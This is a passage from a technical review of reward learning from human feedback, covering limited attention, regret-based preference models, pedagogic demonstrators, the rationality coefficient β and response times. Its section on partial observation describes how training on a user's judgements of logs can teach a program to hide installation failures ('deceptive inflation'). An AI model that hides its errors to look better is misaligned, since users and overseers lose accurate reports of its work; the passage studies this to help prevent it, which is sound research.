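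Their robot instead generates alternatives by adding variations on the demonstrations that should be no harder to produce: the same motion with small random errors, a similar motion that needs fewer joystick commands, and one in which the commands change less. In the coffee task, most of these variations spill more than the person did. Compared with them, her demonstration looks like an attempt to keep the cup upright, and the robot can then do this better than she could.

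Ten students tested the method on three tasks with a seven-jointed robot arm and a joystick that controlled only two directions at a time. The new method estimated the reward weights more accurately and led to lower regret than a learner that assumed people could demonstrate any motion. It also did better than one that added only random errors, and participants preferred it to both. However, the experimenters designed the tasks so that nobody could demonstrate the desired motion, which favours a method that assumes people are doing their best within narrow limits. If a skilled user tilted a cup on purpose, the robot might wrongly straighten it.

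*Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025) applies a similar idea to robots that learn a policy without a reward function. The robot considers actions the person may have intended but didn't manage to show, and looks for a policy that explains all the demonstrations consistently.

### Consideration sets in economics

Marketing researchers call the options that a buyer pays attention to her *consideration set*. Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, study how to infer a buyer's preferences from her purchases when nobody can observe this set. Without further assumptions, nothing can be inferred. Cheung, Lin and Sheu (2026), in *Revealed Attentional Interference*, give a short proof. Suppose someone buys tea on 70% of her visits to a shop and coffee on the rest. She might notice only the drink she buys each time, and then she would buy the same drinks whichever she liked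 better.

Masatlioglu and colleagues add the assumption that removing an option a shopper overlooked doesn't change which other options she considers. If removing Y from the shop makes her switch from Z to something else, she must have noticed Y. She bought Z when Y was available, so she prefers Z to Y.

In their example, a customer likes T best, then X, then Z, then Y, but looks only in the first of two aisles, which holds two products. The shop puts Y and Z there whenever it has them. With all four in stock, she buys Z. When Y sells out, X takes its place and she buys X. When Z sells out too, T moves in and she buys T. Removing Y changed her choice from Z, so she prefers Z to Y, and removing Z changed her choice from X, so she prefers X to Z. She therefore prefers X to Y, even though she never buys X while Y is in stock, and a learner that assumed she saw everything would conclude the opposite.

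The method needs choices from menus that differ in the right way, and it treats each choice as free of noise. Its assumption also fails if removing some boxes she had overlooked makes another one easier to see. A robot could still use the test by removing an option and checking, over several trials, whether the person chooses differently.

Limited attention could also explain why decoys work. Perhaps people notice the nice pen only when there is a plain one beside it. Masatlioglu and colleagues would then infer that people prefer the nice pen to the plain one, but would draw no conclusion about whether they prefer the nice pen to the money.

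Sometimes an observer knows which options a shop or website displayed, but not whether people noticed them. Cheung and colleagues show that the observer can still put an upper limit on the display's influence. Suppose a website displays a product on half of someone's visits, and she would buy it whenever she considered it. If she buys it on only a tenth of her visits, the display caught her attention at most one time in five. Setting a lower limit requires a further assumption about how her attention works without the display.

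Whether the learner has to separate preference from attention depends on how it will use the result. According to Bhattacharya and Martin (2026), in *Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare*, an economist who knows how demand responds to prices and incomes can calculate how much a price change costs consumers without knowing what they considered, as long as the price change doesn't alter what they consider. If people consider fewer products as prices rise, the calculation gives only upper and lower limits on that cost. A tax official could therefore calculate what higher peanut prices would cost shoppers without knowing whether they had overlooked the cheap pack or disliked it. A robot that does the shopping has to know, because it can see both packs and must choose between them.

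### Methods for an unknown menu

Guevara (2026), in *Consistent estimation in logit models using historical choices as practical consideration set*, studies the simple remedy of assuming that a person considers only the options she has chosen before. In the simulations, 1,000 people each considered ten of 100 options. Assuming that everyone considered all 100 made the estimated trade-off between two features 32% too high. With five past choices per person, the remedy reduced the error to 4.6%, which was within chance variation. With 20 or more, it did about as well as knowing which options each person considered.

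Guevara proves that the estimates converge on the true values as the number of people and the number of past choices both grow. This is not very surprising, because with unlimited choices people eventually pick everything they consider. The good results with five choices are more useful, but they have no proof yet. They also hold only for trade-offs, not for the scale of the weights, since a weight of 0.5 was estimated as 0.185. In this report's terms, the method can recover what people care about while badly underestimating β.

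The method also requires the options to stay the same from one choice to the next. When their features varied, as travel times do, the error with five past choices was −13%. The error became negligible only with 40 past choices, and by then three quarters of the simulated people had chosen each of the ten options they considered at least once.

Robots could try to infer attention along with reward. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) does this for simulated people who may overlook obstacles such as traffic cones and parked cars. According to the paper, ordinary inverse reinforcement learning wrongly assumes unlimited attention but may still find a reward function that fits the behaviour adequately, so a good fit doesn't prove that the person saw everything. Such inferences are harder when the record of options is incomplete, even if the missing options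 were visible but unavailable. In the model of *Associative Networks in Decision Making* (2026), the only dependable data in the worst case come from occasions when the record lists every unavailable option as visible.

Language-model developers face the same problem when they learn a reward from answers people have written, because nobody knows which other answers the writer considered. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) list as a limitation that the underlying choice model assumes complete knowledge of the menu. In the practical method they describe, the language model generates answers, and the learner treats the written answer as preferred to them. They consider this reasonable if the written answers are good. But the writer never saw the generated answers, and if they are better than hers, the learner will, like the robot in B3,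 learn to penalise whatever makes them better. Developers can avoid this by showing her a generated answer alongside her own and asking which she prefers, provided she reads both.

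## What the person is judging: total reward, regret or a mistaken belief about events

A learner may know which two clips a person compared and still misinterpret her answer. The standard grounding assumes that she compares the total reward in each clip. She may instead be judging how well the robot acted, or reacting to something she wrongly believes happened. If she is trying to teach the robot, she may choose the more informative clip over the one she prefers.

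### Rewards collected and opportunities missed

Suppose a delivery van loses 1 point for every move, gains 1 for picking up a coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination, which is four moves away. In one clip, it makes two moves away from the destination and picks up a coin. In another, it makes two moves towards the destination. The first clip has a total reward of −1 and the second has −2. The standard model with β = 1 therefore predicts that people will pick the first clip 73% of the time, but most people would presumably pick the second.

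*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* proposes that people compare clips by their *regret*, meaning how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. (This is the regret of a clip, as opposed to the regret of a learner in the previous section.) With β = 1, the two models are:

Total reward: P(ξ₁ preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(ξ₂) − r(ξ₁)))

Regret: P(ξ₁ preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(regret(ξ₁) − regret(ξ₂)))

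where

regret(ξ) = Σ [V\*(state) − Q\*(state, action)]

V\* is what the van can expect to earn from a state if it acts optimally, Q\* is the Q-value of the action it took, and the sum runs over the steps in the clip. If luck plays no part, the sum simplifies to

regret(ξ) = V\*(start) − [r(ξ) + V\*(end)]

| Clip | Total reward | V\* at the end | Regret | Chosen, by total reward | Chosen, by regret |
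|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Away, with a coin | −1 | 44 | 46 − 43 = 3 | 73% | 5% |
| Towards the destination | −2 | 48 | 46 − 46 = 0 | 27% | 95% |

Since both clips start in the same place, V\*(start) cancels. A person who judges by regret therefore compares what each clip would be worth if the van drove perfectly after the last frame, so the grounding function maps each clip to that clip followed by its best continuation. When luck does play a part, as in the earlier lottery example, regret depends on the decision, not the outcome.

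To test both models, the researchers taught Mechanical Turk workers the rules of a similar van game, with points expressed in dollars. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. The regret model gave people's actual answers a probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for the total-reward model and 50% for a coin flip (average prediction losses of 0.57, 0.62 and 0.69), so regret predicted better but neither model predicted well. With small samples of the comparisons, a learner that assumed regret found a near-optimal policy more often than one that assumed total reward. With large samples, both always found one. However, the researchers had collected some of the comparisons specifically to help the total-reward learner, which did worse than random driving without them.

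Regret also has a theoretical advantage. The paper proves that if a learner has unlimited comparisons of every pair of clips, from people who follow the assumed model exactly, comparisons by regret always reveal which policies are best, while comparisons by total reward may not. For example, a gamble might offer an even chance of winning 11 or losing 10. Someone who judges by total reward and makes no errors prefers winning to not playing, and not playing to losing. She would give the same answers if the prize were 9, so they don't reveal whether the gamble is worth taking. Someone who judges by regret prefers both outcomes of the gamble to not playing if the prize is 11, and prefers not playing to either outcome if it is 9.

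Noisy answers would help in this case, because the learner can infer the size of the prize from how often the person gives each answer. They don't help if the learner has added the wrong constant to the reward for every move. Adding 2 points per move doesn't change the difference in total reward between two clips of equal length, but it turns the penalty for driving into a gain, so the van gets the most reward by never arriving.

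The regret model assumes that people recognise good play, which is less likely when they know little about the task. *SP3O* (2026) weakens this assumption. Its judge needs to understand only what would follow from the policy she is evaluating, not what the best policy is.

### Why the standard reading often works anyway

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) explains why so many systems that assume people judge by total reward work even if people judge by regret. A learner that assumes total reward looks for a number for each step so that the sums explain people's choices. If the choices come from regret, these numbers are *optimal advantages*, Q\* − V\*. In the van example, a move towards the destination has an advantage of 0. A move away has an advantage of −2, because one point is lost on the move and another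 on undoing it.

A learner that mistakes these numbers for rewards still finds the best route, because the best action in every state scores 0 and every other action scores less. It also learns faster than it would from the true rewards, because it doesn't have to wait until the van arrives to find out whether a turn was right.

However, comparisons between clips of equal length determine the advantages only up to a constant. If the learner's estimates are all 1.5 too high, driving back and forth earns 1 point per round trip and the van never arrives. Knox and colleagues compared this learner with one that takes the action with the highest advantage, and the two performed differently in 75 of 1,080 simulated runs. In 73 of these, the researchers could predict which would do better from whether the best loop had a positive total and whether the task ought to end. Adding zero-reward steps after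 the end of the task moves the constant towards the right value but doesn't reliably reach it.

Advantages also depend on the current environment. If roadworks blocked the van's usual route, the old advantages would still favour that route, but a learner that knew the true rewards could plan a detour.

Knox and colleagues apply the same reasoning to chatbots. RLHF usually trains a chatbot to give the highest-scoring answer without considering the rest of the conversation. This is short-sighted if the score is a reward. If it is an advantage, the judge has already taken the rest of the conversation into account, and choosing the highest-scoring answer is correct. The calculation is the same either way, so we can't tell from the success of chatbots which model of the judge is right.

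*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) builds regret into the training objective. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) lists total reward and regret as the two mainstream models of preference.

### Training people to fit the model

Designers can try to make people behave more like the model they already have, instead of looking for a better model of people. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried this with the van game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They displayed each clip's total reward or regret, trained people to calculate it, or only changed the question. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the intended rule, first for people who received no such help and then for those who did.

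| Intervention | Total reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Showing the figures with each clip | 49% → 75% | 56% → 76% |
| Training in the same game | 54% → 76% | 69% → 75% |
| Training in one game, testing in another | 60% → 86% | 73% → 73% |
| Changing the question | 55% → 65% | 70% → 69% |

In every experiment, the answers of people who received no help matched regret more closely than total reward, which supports the earlier finding. This also left less room for training to bring answers closer to regret. People who learned to calculate regret in one game and then had to apply it in another found it harder to concentrate than those who had learned to add up rewards. Tiredness may explain why the regret training had no effect on their answers.

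Changing the question is the easiest intervention. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved people towards judging by total reward, while asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect compared with asking "Which path do you prefer?" Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tried two new questions in a version of the game with tunnels that led to random places, but neither significantly moved people towards the model it was meant to encourage.

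Getting people to follow a rule doesn't guarantee a better reward function. People trained in the same game to use the total-reward rule did follow it, but the learner did worse with their answers than with those of untrained people, which the researchers attribute to the rule's identifiability problems. Asked on a seven-point scale how often they agreed with the rule they were taught, these people averaged only 4.2, compared with 6.3 for those trained on regret.

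Each group had only nine or ten people, except in the experiment that displayed the figures. All participants had learned the reward function as the rules of a game, so it is unclear whether the interventions would work on people's own values. The researchers suggest asking about both outcomes and decisions, because the answers complement each other. For example, a person can judge winning the lottery to be a better outcome than losing it and still judge the decision to buy a ticket to be a mistake.

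### When the person sees only part of what happened

A judge may also be wrong about what happened in a clip. Users of a chatbot, for instance, often don't see the web pages it read or the commands it ran. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model such a person as choosing between two observations, o₁ and o₂, on the basis of what she thinks lies behind them:

P(o₁ preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(β · (E₂ − E₁))), with E = Σ B(ξ | o) · r(ξ)

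B(ξ | o) is the probability she gives to trajectory ξ after seeing o, so E is the reward she expects. Her belief is the grounding function. A learner that assumes she sees everything will infer how good each trajectory looks to her rather than how good it is, and will then train a policy to produce trajectories that look good.

Suppose a program can try to install a driver, and the attempt works half the time. A working driver is worth 6 to the user, a failure with an error message −4, a failure with the message hidden −6, and not trying 0. The user sees only a log. If it is empty, she thinks there is a 25% chance that the program hid a failure and a 75% chance that it didn't try, so the expected value she assigns to an empty log is −1.5.

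| Behaviour | True average reward | How it looks on average |
|---|---|---|
| Install and report errors | 0.5 · 6 + 0.5 · (−4) = 1 | 1 |
| Install and hide errors | 0.5 · 6 + 0.5 · (−6) = 0 | 0.5 · 6 + 0.5 · (−1.5) = 2.25 |
| Don't try | 0 | −1.5 |

Training on her choices therefore teaches the program to hide errors. Training would no longer reward hiding them if she thought the probability of a hidden failure was above two thirds.

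Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. They measure two errors, each averaged over the trajectories a policy produces. Overestimation error is how much better the policy's behaviour looks than it is, and underestimation error is how much worse it looks. A policy shows deceptive inflation if its overestimation error is higher than the best policy's and it also looks better than the best policy. The definition doesn't require an intention to deceive.

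The opposite failure is *overjustification*, in which a policy has a lower underestimation error than the best policy but is truly worse. Suppose a program's installation always succeeds but leaves no message, and is worth 6 to the user. She thinks an empty log has only a 50% chance of meaning success, so she values it at 3. The program can also print a long log that proves it succeeded, but she dislikes reading it, which lowers the value to 4. Training then favours the long log. Trusting empty logs more wouldn't solve the problem, because a program that skipped the installation would also leave an empty log and get the same credit.

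They prove that at least one of these failures must occur if the policy that looks best isn't truly best, and the truly best policy doesn't look best. (The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observations.) It rests on a simple identity, in which all quantities are averages:

how good a policy looks = how good it is + overestimation − underestimation

Compared with the best policy, the trained one looks better but is worse. Its overestimation must therefore be higher or its underestimation lower.

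### Correcting for what the person believes

If the learner knows the user's beliefs, it can use them as the grounding, which helps but may not be enough to identify her reward function. In the driver example, her choices show that an empty log is worth −1.5 to her relative to the other options. Values of −6 for a hidden failure and 0 for not trying would explain this, but so would 12 and −6, and a program that acted on the second pair would hide its errors. Lang and colleagues call the set of such undetectable differences between reward functions the *ambiguity*. It depends on the person's beliefs and on which rewards are possible, and in some environments it disappears.

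In four simulated cases based on software installation, the learner that assumed the person saw everything chose the wrong action every time. The learner that knew the person's beliefs chose correctly in three cases, though the researchers attributed one of these to luck. They also proved that a small error in the model of the person's beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred reward, provided there is no ambiguity to begin with.

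People don't assign a probability to every sequence of events that could have produced a log. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) therefore represent a belief as a list of features that the person thinks are present. In an early experiment they describe, evaluators watching a simulated robot hand sometimes thought it was grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. A learner that accounted for this mistake would attribute the evaluators' approval to grasping, which is what they wanted.

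Modeling the person's beliefs can work even if she continues to make mistakes. Suppose she rates pieces of code and gives 1 point to a valid piece without noticing that it has a security hole. A learner that assumes she noticed the hole may conclude that security holes are harmless. A learner that accounts for her mistake concludes only that validity is worth 1 point, and learns nothing about security holes. If she then notices a hole in another valid piece and gives it −4, this learner can infer that a hole lowers the rating by 5 points. In general, the ambiguity disappears if the learner can add and subtract the combinations of features the person believes she has seen to produce every combination that could occur.

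This is difficult because the learner has to know both what the code contains and what she thinks it contains. Lang and Forré show that a broader model can replace an exact model of her beliefs if it can represent all the values and beliefs that the exact one can and her feedback still leaves no ambiguity. They suggest adapting a large pretrained model for this, but their work is theoretical and doesn't test the idea. The approach covers only mistakes about what happened in a clip. A later section discusses how people can also misjudge what an action will lead to.

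### People who choose in order to teach

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, consider a person showing a robot whether it may walk on the grass. The robot already knows that the pavement is fine. If the grass is also fine, a *literal* person, who just takes a good route, walks on the grass half the time and on the pavement the other half. A *pedagogic* person, who wants to inform the robot, always walks on the grass, because that shows the robot that the grass is allowed.

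Now suppose the robot starts with a 50% probability that grass is allowed, and she takes the pavement. A robot that expects a literal person lowers that probability to 0.5 / (0.5 + 1), or 33%. A robot that expects a teacher lowers it to zero, since a teacher would have used the grass if it were allowed. Expecting a teacher when she was just walking makes the robot certain without good reason, while expecting a literal person when she was teaching only leaves it less certain than it could be.

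Milli and Dragan prove that the literal robot's mistake is never the worse of the two in any task where the person and the robot share the same payoff U:

U(teacher, pedagogic robot) ≥ U(teacher, literal robot) ≥ U(literal person, literal robot) ≥ U(literal person, pedagogic robot)

Each robot responds as well as possible to the person it expects, which gives the first and last inequalities. The middle inequality holds because a teacher, by definition, does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal person does. The pedagogic robot does at least as well as the literal one with people who teach exactly as it expects, so the ranking doesn't make the literal robot best overall.

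Real teachers don't behave exactly as the pedagogic robot assumes. Milli and Dragan used demonstrations from an earlier experiment in which 60 people moved through grids with three colours of tile. Each colour was either safe or cost 2 points. Some participants earned points only for their own route. Others knew that a learner would watch them and that its points would be added to their bonus, and they often visited several safe colours or walked in loops over safe tiles. Even when people were trying to teach, the literal robot inferred the costs at least as accurately as the pedagogic one. The difference in that case wasn't statistically significant, but the pedagogic robot had been expected to be clearly more accurate.

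Part of the reason is that people varied. The pedagogic model was a better fit than the literal model for only 70% of the people who were trying to teach. In simulations with this mix of people, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, still higher than the literal robot's. People must therefore also depart from the pedagogic model in ways nobody has identified. This fits the earlier finding that a literal reading of instructions can be safer than a pragmatic one.

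Giving the pedagogic robot a more accurate model of how people behave didn't help either. Milli and Dragan point out that a model can predict choices better but infer rewards worse. In their example, three people have aim A and six have aim B. Of those with aim A, two take the left path and one takes the middle. Of those with aim B, two take the middle and four take the right. A model that matches these frequencies gives the middle path a probability of one third under both aims, so a robot that starts at 50% for each aim stays at 50% after seeing someone take the middle path. A less accurate model, which wrongly gives the middle path a probability of two thirds under aim B, would move the robot to 67% for B. That is the correct figure, because two of the three people who take the middle path have aim B.

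The example works only because the robot's prior is wrong. If the robot had started by giving B a probability of two thirds, the accurate model would have given the correct 67%. A more predictive model can still lead to worse inferences if it is wrong about how people's behaviour depends on their aims, so designers should test it on people whose aims they know.

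## The rationality coefficient and how to set it

Suppose a learner is comparing two reward functions, one that scores route B a point above route A and one that scores A a point above B. Each time the person picks B, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that she prefers B by e^β, which is 2.7 if β is 1 and 20 if β is 3. If the learner assumes β is 3 when it is really 1, it treats each of her choices as if it were three. With a β of 1, she picks the wrong route 27% of the time. If the learner starts from even odds and still assumes 3, seeing one such mistake makes it 95% sure of the wrong reward function.

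The assumed β can also change which reward function fits best. Suppose there are ten routes across a room. The best is worth 5 to the owner, the next best is worth 4, and the other eight are worth 0. She demonstrates the second-best route. The learner considers two reward functions, her true one and one under which all ten routes are worth the same, and initially gives each function a 50% probability.

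| Assumed β | Probability of her choice if she cares | Probability if she doesn't | Posterior on "she cares" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 57% |
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 72% |
| 2.2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.10 | 6% |

The logarithm of the choice probability shows why. With n options, it is approximately

−log n + β · (reward of her choice − average reward) when β is small

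−β · (best reward − reward of her choice) when β is large

When the rationality coefficient β is low, a person's choice of route supports reward functions under which that route beats the average one, as it easily does under their true reward function. When β is high, the support for a reward function depends only on how far the chosen route falls short of the best route under that function.

### What a default of 1 assumes

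Ghosal and colleagues note that earlier work often left β out of the formula, which amounts to setting it to 1, or used one fixed value for every kind of feedback. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) still sets the temperature, 1/β, to 1 "for simplicity".

Setting β to 1 is harmless if the learner can make the rewards as large or small as the data require, but it is an assumption about people if the scale of the rewards is fixed. In *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), two outputs can differ in reward by at most 1. With β at 1, the model could predict that at most 73% of choices would favour the better output, so the paper includes a temperature. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives an example in which people judge a pair correctly 90% of the time, and halving β reduces this to 75%.

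Using one value for every kind of feedback is also hard to justify, because someone who can easily tell which of two driving clips is better may still be bad at driving.

### Calibrating on a known reward

Ghosal and colleagues estimate β by giving people a reward function to pursue and seeing how well they do. The learner then sets β to the value that makes their responses most probable. If someone picks the better of two options 15 times out of 20, and the options differ by 2 points, the odds of a correct choice are 3 to 1, so β is ln(3) / 2, or 0.55.

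The simulations used 10 × 10 grids of tiles in four colours. A reward function gave each colour a weight, and the researchers scaled every set of weights to length 1 so that β had a definite meaning. Each simulated person gave five responses for each of four known reward functions. The learner used these 20 responses to fit β, then inferred an unknown reward function from five more. The researchers did this separately for demonstrations, comparisons and stops, and compared the fitted β with a default of 1 and with the true value. They measured regret on a scale where 0 means doing as well as with the true reward and 1 means doing no better than moving at random.

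When people were very noisy, the fitted β led to much lower regret than the default and did about as well as the true value. When people were more reliable than the default assumed, using the default increased regret only a little, but it made the estimated weights less accurate. The researchers' explanation is that adding a constant to a reward function can leave the best behaviour unchanged. Another likely reason is that a less certain learner averages over a wider spread of weights, so its estimates are smaller but in roughly the right proportions.

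They also simulated people with systematic biases. *Myopic* people gave too little weight to later rewards, *extremal* people focused on the most intense moments, and *optimistic* people overestimated the chance of outcomes they liked. For demonstrations, fitting β reduced regret for myopic and extremal people but didn't help with optimistic ones. For people who were both myopic and extremal, regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with the fitted β and 0.05 with the correct model of the biases.

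Part of the explanation is that the best-fitting β for a myopic person was nearly the same whatever reward she was pursuing, while for an optimistic person it varied, so a value fitted on one reward didn't work for another. But a stable β wasn't enough under extreme myopia, where the fitted model described the behaviour well but still did worse than the correct model because many reward functions explained the behaviour equally well.

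The study with real people had seven participants. Each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. The researchers made the demonstrations hard on purpose: participants steered with the arrow keys at six steps a second, and if they were late, the marker kept moving in its last direction. For comparisons, participants had unlimited time, and the screen showed how many steps each path spent on each colour. The researchers fitted β on four reward functions and tested it on the fifth. Fitting β improved on the default value for demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly.

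This supports calibration when a task is hard to demonstrate, though the evidence is thin. The 35 tests are not independent, because each person contributed five. The learner also needed 20 calibration responses to interpret five others, which is only worthwhile if it can reuse the fitted β many times. Participants were following a table of points on a screen. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that it may be difficult to get someone to adopt a calibration reward in other settings, and suggest estimating β without one by averaging over the possible rewards.

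Payments make it possible to calibrate β on people's own preferences. In *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025), a planner asks people to choose between allocations with different payments and estimates each person's β from their answers. If adding one euro to an option raises how often a person picks it from 50% to 73%, her β is 1 per euro. This works only if each extra euro is worth the same to her.

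### Is it safer to guess low?

Ghosal and colleagues advise erring on the low side when there is no good estimate of β. They support this advice with three propositions, all of which need correcting.

Their Proposition 1 states that if a person always picks the best option, her true reward function is a maximum-likelihood estimate for any assumed β. They argue that no other reward function could give her choice a higher score, because her choice has the highest reward of all the options under the true function. This doesn't follow, since another function might score the same choice higher. The proof also drops the denominator of the choice formula, which leaves out the rewards of the other options.

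The rug example gives a counterexample. Route A scores 0 for sparing the rug and 2 for speed, and route B scores 1 for each. Suppose the owner's weights are in the ratio 3 to 2, which is 0.83 and 0.55 when scaled to length 1. She picks B, as she should. The probability of this choice under weights w is

1 / (1 + exp(−β · w · d))

where d is B's scores minus A's, or (1, −1). Among weights of length 1, those that point in the same direction as d make this probability largest, whatever her true weights are. Here they are 0.71 for sparing the rug and −0.71 for speed. With β = 1, they give her choice a probability of 80%, compared with 57% under her true weights. The maximum-likelihood estimate is therefore that she wants the robot to be slow.

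More data doesn't always solve the problem. Suppose the robot also asks her many times to choose between A and the long detour, which scores 1 for sparing the rug and 0 for speed. She always picks A over the detour and B over A. If the two questions come up equally often and the learner assumes a β of 0.1, its best estimate gives speed about six times the weight of the rug, even with unlimited answers. The robot would then go over the rug, contradicting half of her answers. With an assumed β of 1, the estimated weights are about equal, and with 10, they are close to the true ratio.

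Underestimating β is therefore not always safe, even with a perfectly rational person. The resulting bias is negligible after five or ten answers, so simulations with five answers wouldn't reveal it, but after thousands it determines the result. It arises because the weights have a fixed length, so the learner can't make them larger to compensate for the low β.

Only a weaker version of Proposition 1 holds. If a person picks the best of n options, her true reward function gives that choice a probability of at least 1/n, and this probability never falls as the assumed β rises. The true function also ties for the best fit when the assumed β is zero or infinite. At zero it ties with every other function, and at infinity it ties with every function that makes her choice the best option.

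Proposition 2 states that the learner becomes more confident as the assumed β increases, but the proof only compares β = 0 with infinite β. Between those values, confidence can fall as β increases. In the example with ten routes, the learner is 72% sure of one candidate at β = 1 but back to 50% at β = 2.2.

According to Proposition 3, if the person makes a mistake, the likelihood of her true reward function decreases exponentially as the assumed β increases. The proof only establishes an upper limit that decreases in this way. The likelihood itself can rise at first, and with the ten routes it goes from 0.10 to about 0.29 before it falls. However, the proof does lead to a useful result. Suppose she picks an option that is g points worse than the best, and some false reward function makes that option the best. Bayes' rule then multiplies the odds of the true function against the false one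 by at most

n · exp(−β · g)

If the assumed β is high enough, a single mistake by the person choosing can nearly rule out the true reward function. This is a good reason not to guess high, and it fits the simulations. Guessing low makes sense when there are only a few responses and the person makes mistakes. With a lot of data and rewards of fixed scale, estimating β is better.

### People and questions differ

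A single β for everyone is a rough approximation. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, analysed an earlier experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters knew the true difference each time, so Xing could measure how strongly each person's choices followed it. The coefficients varied sixfold, from 0.45 to 2.70. People who rate chatbot answers probably differ too, although judging angles isn't the same as having preferences.

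*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) gives each annotator a separate β as a measure of commitment, with 0 for someone who answers at random. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) also allows negative values, for people who reliably give the opposite of the right answer. A learner can estimate these coefficients together with the reward, but flipping the signs of all the coefficients and the reward function fits the answers equally well. A policy trained on the flipped reward would pursue what people don't want, so the learner needs outside information, such as answers from a few trusted annotators, to choose between them.

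β can also vary from one question to the next. Xing distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the options are nearly equal from those that are hard because an important difference is easy to miss. People split about evenly in both cases, and the standard model treats both as small differences in reward.

This can reverse a ranking. In an example from the paper, A is better than B and B is better than C, but people easily notice the difference between B and C and have trouble with the other two pairs. Out of 100 comparisons of each pair, A beats B 60 times, A beats C 60 times and B beats C 88 times. The majority is right about every pair, but the Bradley–Terry model still puts B first, because it ranks options by total wins when all pairs come up equally often, and B has 128 wins to A's 120. More answers of the same kind won't help, because we can't tell from choices alone whether people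 found a pair close or overlooked something.

Xing looked for signs of this in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. No single set of scores could fully explain 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. The mismatch was small but larger than expected by chance (p = 0.008), and counting ties as half a win weakened the result (p = 0.06). Xing acknowledges that pooling different people and prompts could produce the same pattern.

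### Lowering β where a bias is likely

To set β separately for each comparison, *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* uses a language model as judge, which estimates the probability D that a person's preference reflects a cognitive bias. The comparison then gets

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k · (θ − D)))

In the main experiment, k was 30 and θ was 0.4, so β drops sharply as D passes 0.4, from 0.95 at D = 0.3 to 0.05 at D = 0.5.

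That experiment used about 29,000 test cases covering 29 biases, each converted into a pair of answers, one sound and one biased. The researchers simulated people's preferences rather than collecting them, favouring the biased answer by three to one. They trained a reward model on these preferences and used it to train a language model. With β fixed at 1, the trained model chose the sound answer only 1.8% of the time, down from 42.4% before any training. With the adjusted β, it chose the sound answer 67.6% of the time. When the simulated preferences favoured the biased answer by five to one, the figures were 53.5% with the adjusted β and 1.8% with β fixed at 1.

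A smaller dataset of 205 questions gave a similar result, with 49.2% sound answers compared with about 10% for fixed values of β, though the test set had only 21 questions. On the same dataset, lowering β for every question that might provoke a bias, whichever answer the person preferred, did no better than the default, so the judge has to assess the answer the person chose.

These gains depend on how well the judge detects each bias. For the 21 biases it detected more than 85% of the time, the share of sound answers rose by over 80 percentage points. For the four it detected at close to chance, the share rose by one point at most. Every pair contained one sound answer and one biased one, so identifying the biased answer also identified the sound one. The experiment compared the method with fixed and random values of β, but not with a reward model trained directly on the judge's verdicts,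 which might have done as well without any human preferences. The method would be more useful on real data, where people's answers contain information the judge lacks, but there a wrong judge could also discard sincere preferences.

### What response times add

People usually decide faster when they have a strong preference. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) uses a standard psychological account of this, the *drift-diffusion model*. While a person compares two options, evidence builds up at a rate equal to the difference in reward, g, with random fluctuations. She decides when the total reaches a threshold, a, in favour of either option. The model gives

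P(better option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2a · g))

average decision time = (a / g) · tanh(a · g)

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1. The choice probability is the Bradley–Terry model with β = 2a, so on this account a high β means that someone waits for more evidence before deciding.

Suppose two people each pick the better of two options 88% of the time, but one takes 0.76 seconds on average and the other takes 3.05. Their choices alone do not distinguish them. According to the model, the faster person has a threshold of 1 and sees a difference of 1 between the options, while the slower one has a threshold of 2 and sees a difference of only 0.5. Decision times can therefore separate β from strength of preference, if the model is right and the random fluctuations are equally large for both people.

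Response times are most useful when preferences are strong. With a threshold of 1, doubling the difference from 2 to 4 only raises the share of correct choices from 98.2% to 99.97%, but it cuts the average time by almost half. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, prove that a learner's error grows exponentially with the size of the reward weights if it uses only choices, and far more slowly if it also uses response times. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) shows that response times can let a learner adapt to people it hasn't seen when choices alone can't. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses response times to recover the average preference of an anonymous group.

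Much of the supporting evidence comes from simulated people who follow the drift-diffusion model. Sawarni and colleagues used real pairs of images but generated both the choices and the response times. The 2024 study fitted the model to three datasets of human decisions, then simulated new decisions from it. Using response times made the learner better at finding each person's favourite option, but this improvement doesn't test whether the model describes people well enough.

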